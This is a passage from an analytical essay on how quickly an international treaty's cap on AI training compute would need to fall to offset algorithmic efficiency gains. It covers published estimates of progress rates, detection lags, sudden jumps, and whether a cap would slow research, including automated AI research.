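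The answers can differ widely, as an invented example on the scale of Ho and colleagues, with k at 0.168, shows. Model A has the highest score of any model, 2.00, after training on 10^25 FLOP. A year later, model B takes the top score with 2.42 after training on 4 × 10^25 FLOP. In the same month, a smaller developer releases model C, which scores 2.00 after training on 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Comparing A with B measures frontier progress. The score rose by 0.42. Quadrupling the compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23, of that rise, and better algorithms and data account for the remaining 0.19. So g is e^(0.19/0.168), or about 3. Comparing A with C measures catch-up progress. The same score took a twentieth of the compute, so g is 20.

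Both calculations are correct. Model C's developer knew that a score of 2.00 was possible, may have read how A's developer reached it, and could have trained C on A's answers. B's developer had none of this help. C's recipe, given 10^25 FLOP, also might not produce a model as good as A's recipe would with twenty times as much compute, because if C owes most of its efficiency to copying A, its developer would have nothing to copy beyond A's level.

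Alibaba's Qwen models are a real example of catch-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a g of about 40. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, which helps its scores, but Scher found that the base versions of the two models, before post-training, also scored very close to each other.

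The right measure of algorithmic progress depends on the treaty's target. Once somebody has reached a given capability, E(t), the fall in the compute it requires, is catch-up progress. A cap meant to freeze AI at today's best level therefore has to fall as fast as catch-up progress, the faster of the two rates. If the aim is to stay below a dangerous level of capability that no model has reached, frontier progress is the better guide until somebody reaches that level, because there is no dangerous model to copy.

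### Gains that depend on scale

So far we have assumed that g, a rate per year, is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training their own models. They took a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed after each change to reach the same error.

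Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Other studies estimate the savings from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including those estimates brings the total to about 76, far below the 22,000 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

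The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy error level and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues note that the 2024 study estimated a factor of 60 for the same switch. Their own estimate rises to 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023.

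They found one other large gain that depends on scale. In 2020 an influential paper by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training data should grow as fast as model size, a result named after their model, Chinchilla. Assuming developers had followed the earlier advice, correcting the balance cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. All the gains in the reconstruction multiply to a factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the new balance of data and model size account for 88% of the total gain.

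On this account, developers with small budgets gained much less from the same inventions. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have become only 20 times more efficient over the period, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers build ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, which would count as no progress.

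This makes it hard to project the past rate forward. Developers have already made both of the big changes. A new treaty would start from current models, and its parties would need to know how much the next methods will improve on them, which they can't learn from a comparison with LSTMs. If scale produces much of the gain, a cap that limits scale could also lower g.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive, but it comes from tiny models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and in Ho's account for Epoch AI the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about four orders of magnitude. Small errors in slope would change those results a great deal. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. The researchers also ran no experiments on data.

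### Better data, larger teachers and longer thinking

Ho was suspicious of his own numbers because a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would add up to about a millionfold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The two models aren't different enough in design to explain that. He thinks better data accounts for most of it, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Since GPT-2, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about.

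Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a published model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7. With both together, g was only 1.57, which compounds to a factor of about 15 over the period, well below 44, the product of the separate gains.

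They give several reasons why this figure is lower than 3. Their runs were too small for some improvements to help, they left out synthetic data and better tokenisation, and the result depends heavily on the recipe and dataset they chose for each year, which may not have been the best available. Data quality may also matter less at the frontier, because bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model has room for a lot of it. Their split between data and recipes might therefore not hold at 10^24 FLOP.

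Gains from data and gains from code matter equally for a compute cap, since both let developers do more below the limit, but they may not continue at the same rate. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and choosing better pages from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more again, citing changes to network design at DeepSeek and Google and a new training method called Muon. He also includes reinforcement learning, although it started to work partly because better data had made models good enough to succeed at some tasks on their own.

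Distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate another model, also makes efficiency gains harder to measure. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if the compute used to train BERT is ignored, and researchers usually count only the final training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis, but this is difficult to do because companies seldom reveal which models are distilled. Scher sees no reason to exclude them from a measure of catch-up, since developers will keep learning from existing models unless somebody stops them.

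None of the yearly estimates fully captures post-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Ho collects some partial figures in his essay for Epoch AI. One 2023 study found that individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Another study found that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about a factor of ten on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic informally estimates post-training progress at a factor of 3 a year, but has not published its reasoning. If that gain multiplied fully with a factor of 3 a year from pre-training, g would be 9, though the two gains may overlap.

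Reasoning models perform better partly because they use more compute per answer. Scher scored them at their highest setting, so a model that makes up for less training compute by using more compute to answer looks more efficient in his data. He doesn't think this matters much for catastrophic risk, because answers cost little. In one study, producing a working cyberattack with AI cost about $24. His critic replied that running costs matter for most economically useful tasks today, and that counting only training compute overstates progress.

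Prices provide a rough check. Scher calculates that the price per token for a given capability fell by a factor of 37 a year at the median, but newer models use many more tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the extra tokens and found that the cost of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For open models, the factor was about 3 a year after they removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Scher treats these figures as weak evidence for a lower g, because they measure the cost of running models rather than training them.

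### What the estimates of 2026 add

Ho's essay contains the most useful recent estimate, because he tried to include all training compute and weighed the earlier studies against each other. His best guess for g is 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change from day to day. As a check, he compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but does far worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests a g of 2 to 5.

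Some estimates still put the gain at a factor of 3 or 4 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three: the eight-month halving from the 2024 study, a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the factor of 3 a year derived from falling prices. The three are close, but one concerns the error of pre-trained models and another the cost of running finished ones, so they don't really confirm each other.

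| Source | Period | What it measures | g per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given error | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Known changes in pre-training, without better data | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Public recipes and datasets in small runs | 1.57 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Compute for a given capability, from the most capable models | 6 |
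| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including distillation and some post-training | 16 to 60 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Recent years | All training compute | 10 |

Small experiments on pre-training give the lowest values, studies of released models that include some post-training give higher ones, and catch-up gives the highest. This order is expected if all the researchers were roughly right about different quantities. But it is weaker evidence for that than six independent measurements would be, because Ho and Scher both relied on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and any error in those estimates would affect both.

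The two ends of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 measure different things, so it is not a confidence interval for a single number. The lower end is an average for pre-training up to 2023, and the upper end is one way of averaging catch-up over the next two and a half years. For a cap meant to contain a capability that already exists, 3 looks too low because it leaves out post-training and most of the help that later developers get from earlier models. A figure between 10 and 20 fits the recent evidence better, but Ho's and Scher's intervals both extend down to 2.

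## How fast the cap would have to fall

Once negotiators have settled on g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the schedule is a matter of arithmetic. To hold the effective compute of the largest lawful training run constant, they need a cap after t years of

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall by a share of 1 − 1/g each year, halving every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The table starts at 10^24 FLOP and uses five values of g. The long-run estimate for pre-training is 3, the main result of Ho and colleagues is 6, and Ho's later best guess, in his essay for Epoch AI, is 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median of 16 and a weighted average of 60.

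| g | Cut each year | Halving time | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months | 10^23 | 10^21 | 10^19 |
| 16 | 94% | 3.0 months | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 9.5 × 10^17 |
| 60 | 98% | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^15 |

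The percentages make the faster rates look more alike than they are. A 94% cut leaves about 6% of the cap each year and a 98% cut leaves less than 2%, so after five years the two caps differ by a factor of more than 700. The last figure in the table would be unworkable as a cap, because a single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed would exceed it in about four seconds. Inspectors would have lost the ability to enforce the cap long before it fell that low.

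The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, gives a lower range. Citing a 2024 study, it estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, so the parties would have to cut the cap by between a half and five sixths each year. A 2024 study covers few if any reasoning models, so the range is a doubtful guide for a treaty signed now.

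### Matching the rate to the aim

For a capability that some model already has, the cap would have to fall at the rate of catch-up progress, which is probably a factor of 10 to 20 a year. That means cutting the cap by 90% to 95% a year. For capabilities that no model has reached, the cap would have to fall at the rate of frontier progress, which is closer to the table's rows for 3 and 6.

Both rates matter for a cap set far below the best existing models. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the cap were left at 10^24 FLOP, developers who obeyed it would start a hundredfold behind but have better models to learn from. They would catch up in 1.7 years at g = 16, compared with 4.2 years at g = 3.

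It is less clear how quickly developers would move beyond today's best model. Suppose the danger line lies at ten times that model's effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency at the frontier triples each year. If developers can build on what they copied as well as if they had invented it, they need another 2.1 years after matching today's best model and reach the line after 3.8 years in total. But Ho points out in his Epoch AI essay that distillation reduces the compute needed for a known capability without making higher capabilities reachable with the same compute. If copying doesn't help developers get beyond the model they copied, they need the whole thousandfold gain from better methods of their own, which takes ln 1000 / ln 3, or 6.3 years. Existing measurements don't settle which case is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether the parties can wait nearly four years or more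 than six before the first cut.

If anyone trains a model beyond the line, the slower rate no longer applies, because others can then copy that model. Barnett thinks states may never be able to verify that a rival has deleted every copy of a trained model. The parties would probably have to stay on the faster schedule permanently.

### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose the parties cut the cap by a factor h each year while the true rate of progress is g. After t years the largest lawful run has

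(g / h)^t

times the effective compute they intended. If h is 3 and g is 10, the excess is 3.3-fold after one year, 11-fold after two and 37-fold after three.

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, multiplying compute by 37 adds 0.168 × ln 37, or about 0.61 points. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 0.56 points more than GPT-4.5, and the best models have lately gained about 0.55 points a year. So three years after the parties set out to freeze AI, it would have advanced by roughly one year's progress at the recent rate. By the researchers' rough conversion into time horizons, the permitted AI could complete tasks about nine times as long as the parties intended.

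If the parties instead cut the cap tenfold a year and progress is only threefold, the cap after three years is 10^21 FLOP, when 3.7 × 10^22 would have been as strict as they intended. They have banned every training run between those sizes for no gain in safety, and the best model anyone may train has less than 3% of the intended effective compute. Lawful models would get worse each year. On the same scale, they would lose 0.61 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Some useful work would be lost, although Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorize exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

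If the cap falls too fast, the parties can raise it, and developers will train the missing models a few years late. The parties may be unable to correct a cap that fell too slowly. Barnett observes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so controlling its use is far harder than preventing its creation. This is a good reason to choose a g above the best guess, but not to choose the highest published figure, because a g of 60 a year would soon leave hardly any lawful training.

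Parties that discover the first mistake have to correct the level of the cap as well as the rate at which it falls. If they learn after three years that g is 10 and begin cutting tenfold a year from the existing cap, the 37-fold excess remains. To remove it, they need a single extra cut by a factor of 37, and even that does not affect the models trained in the meantime.

Estimates of g can change nearly sevenfold, as Scher's did when it rose from 3 in the draft treaty to 20 for catch-up progress. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he wrote that he should have known the old figure was wrong, because it covered only pre-training. The draft treaty sets no fixed yearly cut, but if it had cut the cap threefold each year and his later estimate were right, the largest legal run after three years would have had almost 300 times the intended effective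 compute.

### Room for lags and jumps

Even with the right g, a technical body can lower the cap only for progress it knows about. A company may use a new method for months before it publishes anything or releases a model. Evaluators need time to test the model, and the parties need time to agree on a cut. Let L be the total delay in years. The body then knows the efficiency of L years ago, E(t − L). If it sets the cap at C0 / E(t − L), the largest lawful run has an effective compute of

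C0 × E(t) / E(t − L) = C0 × g^L.

To compensate for the lag, the parties must set the cap lower by a factor of g^L. If they change the cap only once a year, it must still be strict enough on the last day before the next change, so L must also include the interval between changes.

| g | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
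| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 |

A test by Ho and colleagues bears on one part of how short L could be. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which AI capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast, then measured how long their statistical method took to detect the change. It took two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up together. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the data contained no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

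A body that cut the cap at every such alarm would often do so unnecessarily, but waiting for confirmation would lengthen L. Detection might also be harder than in the simulation, which included as many as 600 models over a decade, because a world under a cap would probably produce fewer strong models to compare. The body would also need to know how much compute went into each model to tell whether a rise in capability came from better algorithms. Two to three months is best read as a lower limit for detection alone, excluding the time needed to decide on a response. Six months to a year seems a more realistic total.

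So far, progress has been smooth. But it can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, almost two years' progress at g = 3. They worry about jumps more than about the steady trend, because a steady trend would give plenty of warning that the treaty was becoming unstable and a jump might give very little. If a jump of size J could happen before the body notices, the cap has to be lower by a further factor of J:

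C(t) = A(t) / (E(t − L) × g^L × J)

where A(t) is the effective compute the parties are willing to permit. With g = 10, a lag of six months and a possible jump as large as the transformer, the margin is 3.2 × 7.2, or about 23. Parties that would otherwise choose 10^24 FLOP would have to start at 4.4 × 10^22.

This margin lowers the cap at every date without making it fall faster. After a jump in efficiency, the body measures the change and cuts the cap by J, which restores the margin for the next jump.

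The formula counts some progress twice, because measured averages of g already include past jumps. Parties that use an average g and a separate J will therefore be stricter than they need to be. The overlap could be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If future progress were similarly concentrated, a lag would matter less between jumps, and J would make up more of the margin. But the benefit of those two changes grew as developers scaled up their models, so much of it arrived over years, leaving time to react.

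Heim and Koessler write that placing a reporting threshold below the frontier creates a large margin of safety, but is also the choice most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless. A cap set the same way would stop those developers from training the models at all.

### The delay before the treaty takes effect

Negotiators choose a starting cap using the algorithms they know about, and the treaty takes effect later. If D years pass in between, a figure of C_draft at the time of drafting has to become

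C_start = C_draft / g^D

on the first day. MIRI assumes one to two years, so the last two columns of the table above give the correction. At g = 3 it is modest. At g = 10, a cap of 10^24 should have become 10^23 or even 10^22 by the time it applies, and the second of those is the level at which MIRI wants monitoring to begin. At g = 16 and a delay of two years, the cap would start below that level.

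Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress, but they don't calculate how much progress it would absorb. If the aim is to keep new models below today's best, and the best took 10^26 FLOP, the buffer is a factor of 100. With g = 10, a one-year delay uses up a factor of 10 and a six-month lag another 3.2. That leaves a factor of about 3 for a sudden jump, less than half of what a jump like the transformer would need. A two-year delay would use up the whole buffer before the treaty starts. With g = 3, a one-year delay and a six-month lag would leave enough of the buffer to absorb a 19-fold jump.

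Enforcement would begin even later. The draft gives states 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. At g = 10, algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles in that time.

The compute used to train the largest models would also keep growing until a cap applied. It has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with the report's range for algorithmic progress, this means effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. A lower starting cap would not affect models trained during negotiations, because MIRI's terms allow people to keep them. Parties that want a freeze should therefore specify whether they mean the level of the best model when the treaty is drafted or when it takes effect. They should also attach a date to the cap, for instance 10^24 FLOP with the algorithms of January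 2027, so that the technical body can adjust it for newer algorithms on the day the treaty takes effect.

### Which inputs matter most

With a constant g, all of these corrections fit into one line:

log C(t) = log A − (D + L + t) × log g − log J

t is the time since the treaty took effect, and A is what the parties would have permitted with the algorithms available at the drafting date. The formula multiplies every period of time by the rate g, so an error in g has a larger effect when those periods are longer. The next table shows how far each input could move the cap three years into the treaty. g is 10, the delay is eighteen months and the lag is six months, except in rows that vary them. The range for g is Ho's 80% interval, and the ranges for the danger line and the jump are illustrative.

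| Input | Range | Highest cap divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress, g | 2 to 50 | about 10 million |
| Danger line, as a multiple of today's best model | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| Possible jump, J | none to 30 | 30 |
| Delay before the treaty takes effect, D | 1 to 2 years | 10 |
| Lag, L | 3 months to 1 year | 5.6 |
| Model that sets the starting point | Grok 4 or GPT-5 | 5 |

The last row reflects Ho and colleagues' observation that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Negotiators who based the cap on Grok 4's training compute would set it five times too high from the start, so they should use the model known to have that capability with the least training compute, rather than the first.

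The choice of capability also affects g, and in an extreme case it can matter more than every other factor. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates how quickly the compute needed to classify images fell at different levels of accuracy. For 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, a g of about 3. For 88%, near the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a g of about 250,000. A cap should not be lowered at that rate. When only the newest models have a capability, the record is too short to separate a trend from the differences between a few models, so g should not be based on that capability.

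Regular measurement could shrink the factor in the first row of the table. If the technical body knew E accurately each year, uncertainty about g would apply only to the coming year and the six-month lag, and the factor would fall from about 10 million to 125, close to the factor for the danger line. But Ho's interval of 2 to 50 describes progress that has already happened, so repeating today's studies every year would leave most of the uncertainty. A treaty body would at least have better data than today's researchers, because the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges states to report the compute of their larger runs.

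## Whether a cap slows the progress it must offset

How fast a cap has to fall depends on g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, but the cap may also change g. Researchers discover better algorithms partly by training models, which the cap restricts. If the cap slowed progress from tenfold to threefold a year, the parties would have to cut it by a factor of 27 instead of 1,000 over three years.

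There are reasons to expect a cap to slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas show their value only in large training runs. Companies that cannot sell more capable models may also spend less on research. But AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up, and a training cap does little to limit their work once they exist.

### What it took to invent today's methods

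AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. But OpenAI is a rich company that chose to use that much, and a discovery might need much less.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute went into particular discoveries. He chose two open models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pre-training innovations used in them, from 2014 to 2024. For each innovation, he calculated from the original paper the total FLOP used to train all the models in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

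Training the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including all the variants its inventors trained for comparison. They used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave at most sixteen H100s unmonitored. At the speed they assume, sixteen H100s could repeat all that training in about 42 minutes.

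Other innovations, nine of the 36, needed fast hardware but hardly any total compute. ZeRO, a way to spread a model's memory over many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s but negligible FLOP. Most of the nine were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers could use no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

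His compute cap is also stricter than a treaty's because it limits the total compute a researcher uses over a period, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas a treaty cap limits each training run. The table below applies several caps to his figures, treating all the experiments behind an innovation as one run.

| Cap | Innovations still possible, of 36 | Innovations from 2024 still possible, of 8 |
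|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 8 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 0 |

MIRI's starting cap of 10^24 FLOP would not have prevented any of them. If the parties cut that cap tenfold a year, it would take three years to reach the level that rules out half the list. Even then, researchers could divide their experiments into many smaller runs, although the draft treaty counts a large hyperparameter search (training repeatedly to find the best settings) as a training run.

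The last column suggests that a cap would hamper current research more than the whole list implies. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, a typical new method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers with large budgets tend to run large experiments, so the trend doesn't show that new methods require that much compute.

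The study's biggest gap is that it covers only successes. A research group may try many ideas for each one that works, and papers seldom report how much compute the failures used. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about this. He also leaves out earlier work that an innovation built on and later papers that tested it at larger scale. These omissions make a cap look less restrictive than it would be. But researchers short of compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner, so they could probably have made the same discoveries with less.

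The result for eight H100s also rests on a small sample, because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. The study excludes all post-training, as well as closed models, whose developers often work at the largest scale. It gives every innovation equal weight, so one that modestly reduces memory use counts as much as the transformer.

### What small training runs would miss

In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance of model size and data matter far more than the other innovations. Every cap in the table would have allowed the transformer. The Chinchilla experiments took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, so a cap of 10^23 would have ruled them out, at least as a single run. The mistake they corrected came partly from studying models that were too small, and it does the most harm in large runs, so a cap could have both delayed the discovery and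 made it less useful.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that limits on compute, including limits set by regulators, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so researchers confined to small runs might discard it. Some apparent progress may also come from existing methods yielding larger gains as scale increases. A cap would end that kind of progress even if researchers kept working.

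A falling cap would also push developers towards smaller runs, where such methods save less. The reconstructed gains up to 2023 were 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16. Suppose future methods depend on scale to the same degree, and their benefit shrinks smoothly as runs get smaller. If they save a factor of J at the starting cap C0, then at a lower cap C they save

F(C) = J × (C / C0)^s

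where s is ln(3,360 / 20) / ln(1.3 × 10^6), or about 0.36. To keep effective compute constant, the parties need C × F(C) = C0, which gives

C = C0 / J^(1/(1 + s)).

When new methods have cut the compute needed at the original scale by a factor of 3,360, the cap has to be only about 385 times lower. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, not the 3 × 10^20 given by the simple formula C0 / E. So if gains depend on scale, a technical body should measure them in runs of the size the current cap allows, because measurements from larger runs would lead it to lower the cap too far.

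This calculation shows how large the effect could be, but it is not a forecast. The figures are extrapolated from tiny models, and they describe methods developed while compute was growing, when methods suited to large runs were the most valuable. Under a cap, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Barnett expects this shift, which would reduce how much scale dependence slows progress.

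### Whether companies would spend less on research

Nobody has measured how a cap would affect research spending, but a simple model shows how much spending matters. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the returns to software research with a number r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They estimate that r is roughly 1 to 4 and that efficiency has been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year.

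If r is 2, the total research done must have been doubling every year to produce that gain. Suppose that after the treaty takes effect, companies keep spending what they spend now but stop increasing it. Total research then grows in a straight line and efficiency grows as

E(t) = (1 + t × ln 2)^2.

After three years, efficiency is 9.5 times its starting value, compared with 64 times if spending had kept growing. If companies halve their spending, it is 4.2 times. So progress could slow sharply even if no researcher lost their job, because each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

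A cap alone probably would not hold down spending on algorithmic research. A company barred from training a larger model can still profit from a cheaper one. If new algorithms remain legal, finding them may be the best way left to get ahead of competitors who face the same compute limit. Chips once used to train the largest models would also be free for experiments. Spending is more likely to fall if the treaty restricts the research itself.

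### When AI systems do the research

So far, g has depended on how many people work on algorithms and how much compute they have. Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems took over all the research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, because the easier improvements have gone. It therefore takes

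2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and progress accelerates, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace. Below 1, progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's studies of how efficiency has grown with the number of researchers. For image recognition, the central value is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, the estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards to 1 to 4 to account for improvements these studies leave out, such as new capabilities and post-training.

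But this progress happened while researchers were getting more compute every year. Some of it may have come from easy discoveries at scales nobody had tried, which would run out on fixed hardware. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2. They don't go lower because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and researchers can learn a lot from small runs. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also concentrate on methods that need little training, such as better prompts and software tools built around a model.

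The revised range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and a treaty would struggle to keep up with either. Suppose full automation cuts the first doubling time to one month, about what Eth and Davidson consider plausible. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about 32-fold in ten months. The parties would have to lower a cap of 10^24 to about 3 × 10^22 within that time. If r is 2, the same gain takes about twelve weeks. A technical body that needs six months to a year to detect progress and respond would not yet have completed its first reduction of the cap.

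A falling cap would slow automated research in one way that fixed hardware does not, because the largest permitted experiment would keep shrinking. But it wouldn't limit how many copies of a finished model could do research, because it applies only to training. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it once training ends. A cap that left training clusters idle would free their chips for automated research, unless inspectors also controlled what else the chips were used for.

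It is uncertain when AI will be able to automate AI research. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that coding assistants had roughly doubled their productivity while programming. But programming is only part of research, and a shortage of compute or good ideas could still delay the rest. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts with median dates ranging from 2028, which is also OpenAI's target, to 2033.

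MIRI wants its cap in place before anyone trains such a system, which would prevent this source of progress. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to do research that would much advance the creation of superintelligence. That assessment is more than a year old, and the treaty would let people keep using every model made before it took effect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that once a model can automate AI research, states would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, even on small clusters.

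### Holding the methods still

MIRI's alternative is to stop algorithmic progress directly, so that the cap has less to offset. Its list of approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP covers almost everything that affects the finished model: network design, training algorithms, tokenization, data selection and generation, and ways of dividing work between chips. The list leaves out methods such as prompting, which don't change the model's parameters.

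The treaty would also restrict research into new training methods for general-purpose AI, including any that greatly reduce the compute needed. It would likewise restrict research into training spread over many sites, better AI chips and ways of making them. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing research in the prohibited categories. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

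To see how much this could achieve, suppose the restrictions block a share b of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The yearly rate falls from g to g^(1 − b), and the cap after t years becomes

C(t) = C0 / g^((1 − b) × t).

The table below shows the cuts if g would otherwise be 10. The last column shows how long it would be until a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could match what a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve on the first day.

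| Share of progress blocked | Yearly rate that remains | Cut needed after 3 years | Cut needed after 10 years | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 1,000-fold | 10 billion-fold | 2 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 32-fold | 100,000-fold | 4 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4-fold | 100-fold | 10 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2-fold | 10-fold | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | none | none | never |

Blocking half of all algorithmic progress would make a falling cap much easier to tolerate for a few years, but it wouldn't be enough for a treaty meant to last decades. Blocking 90% would let the parties leave the cap almost unchanged for several years, with occasional corrections.

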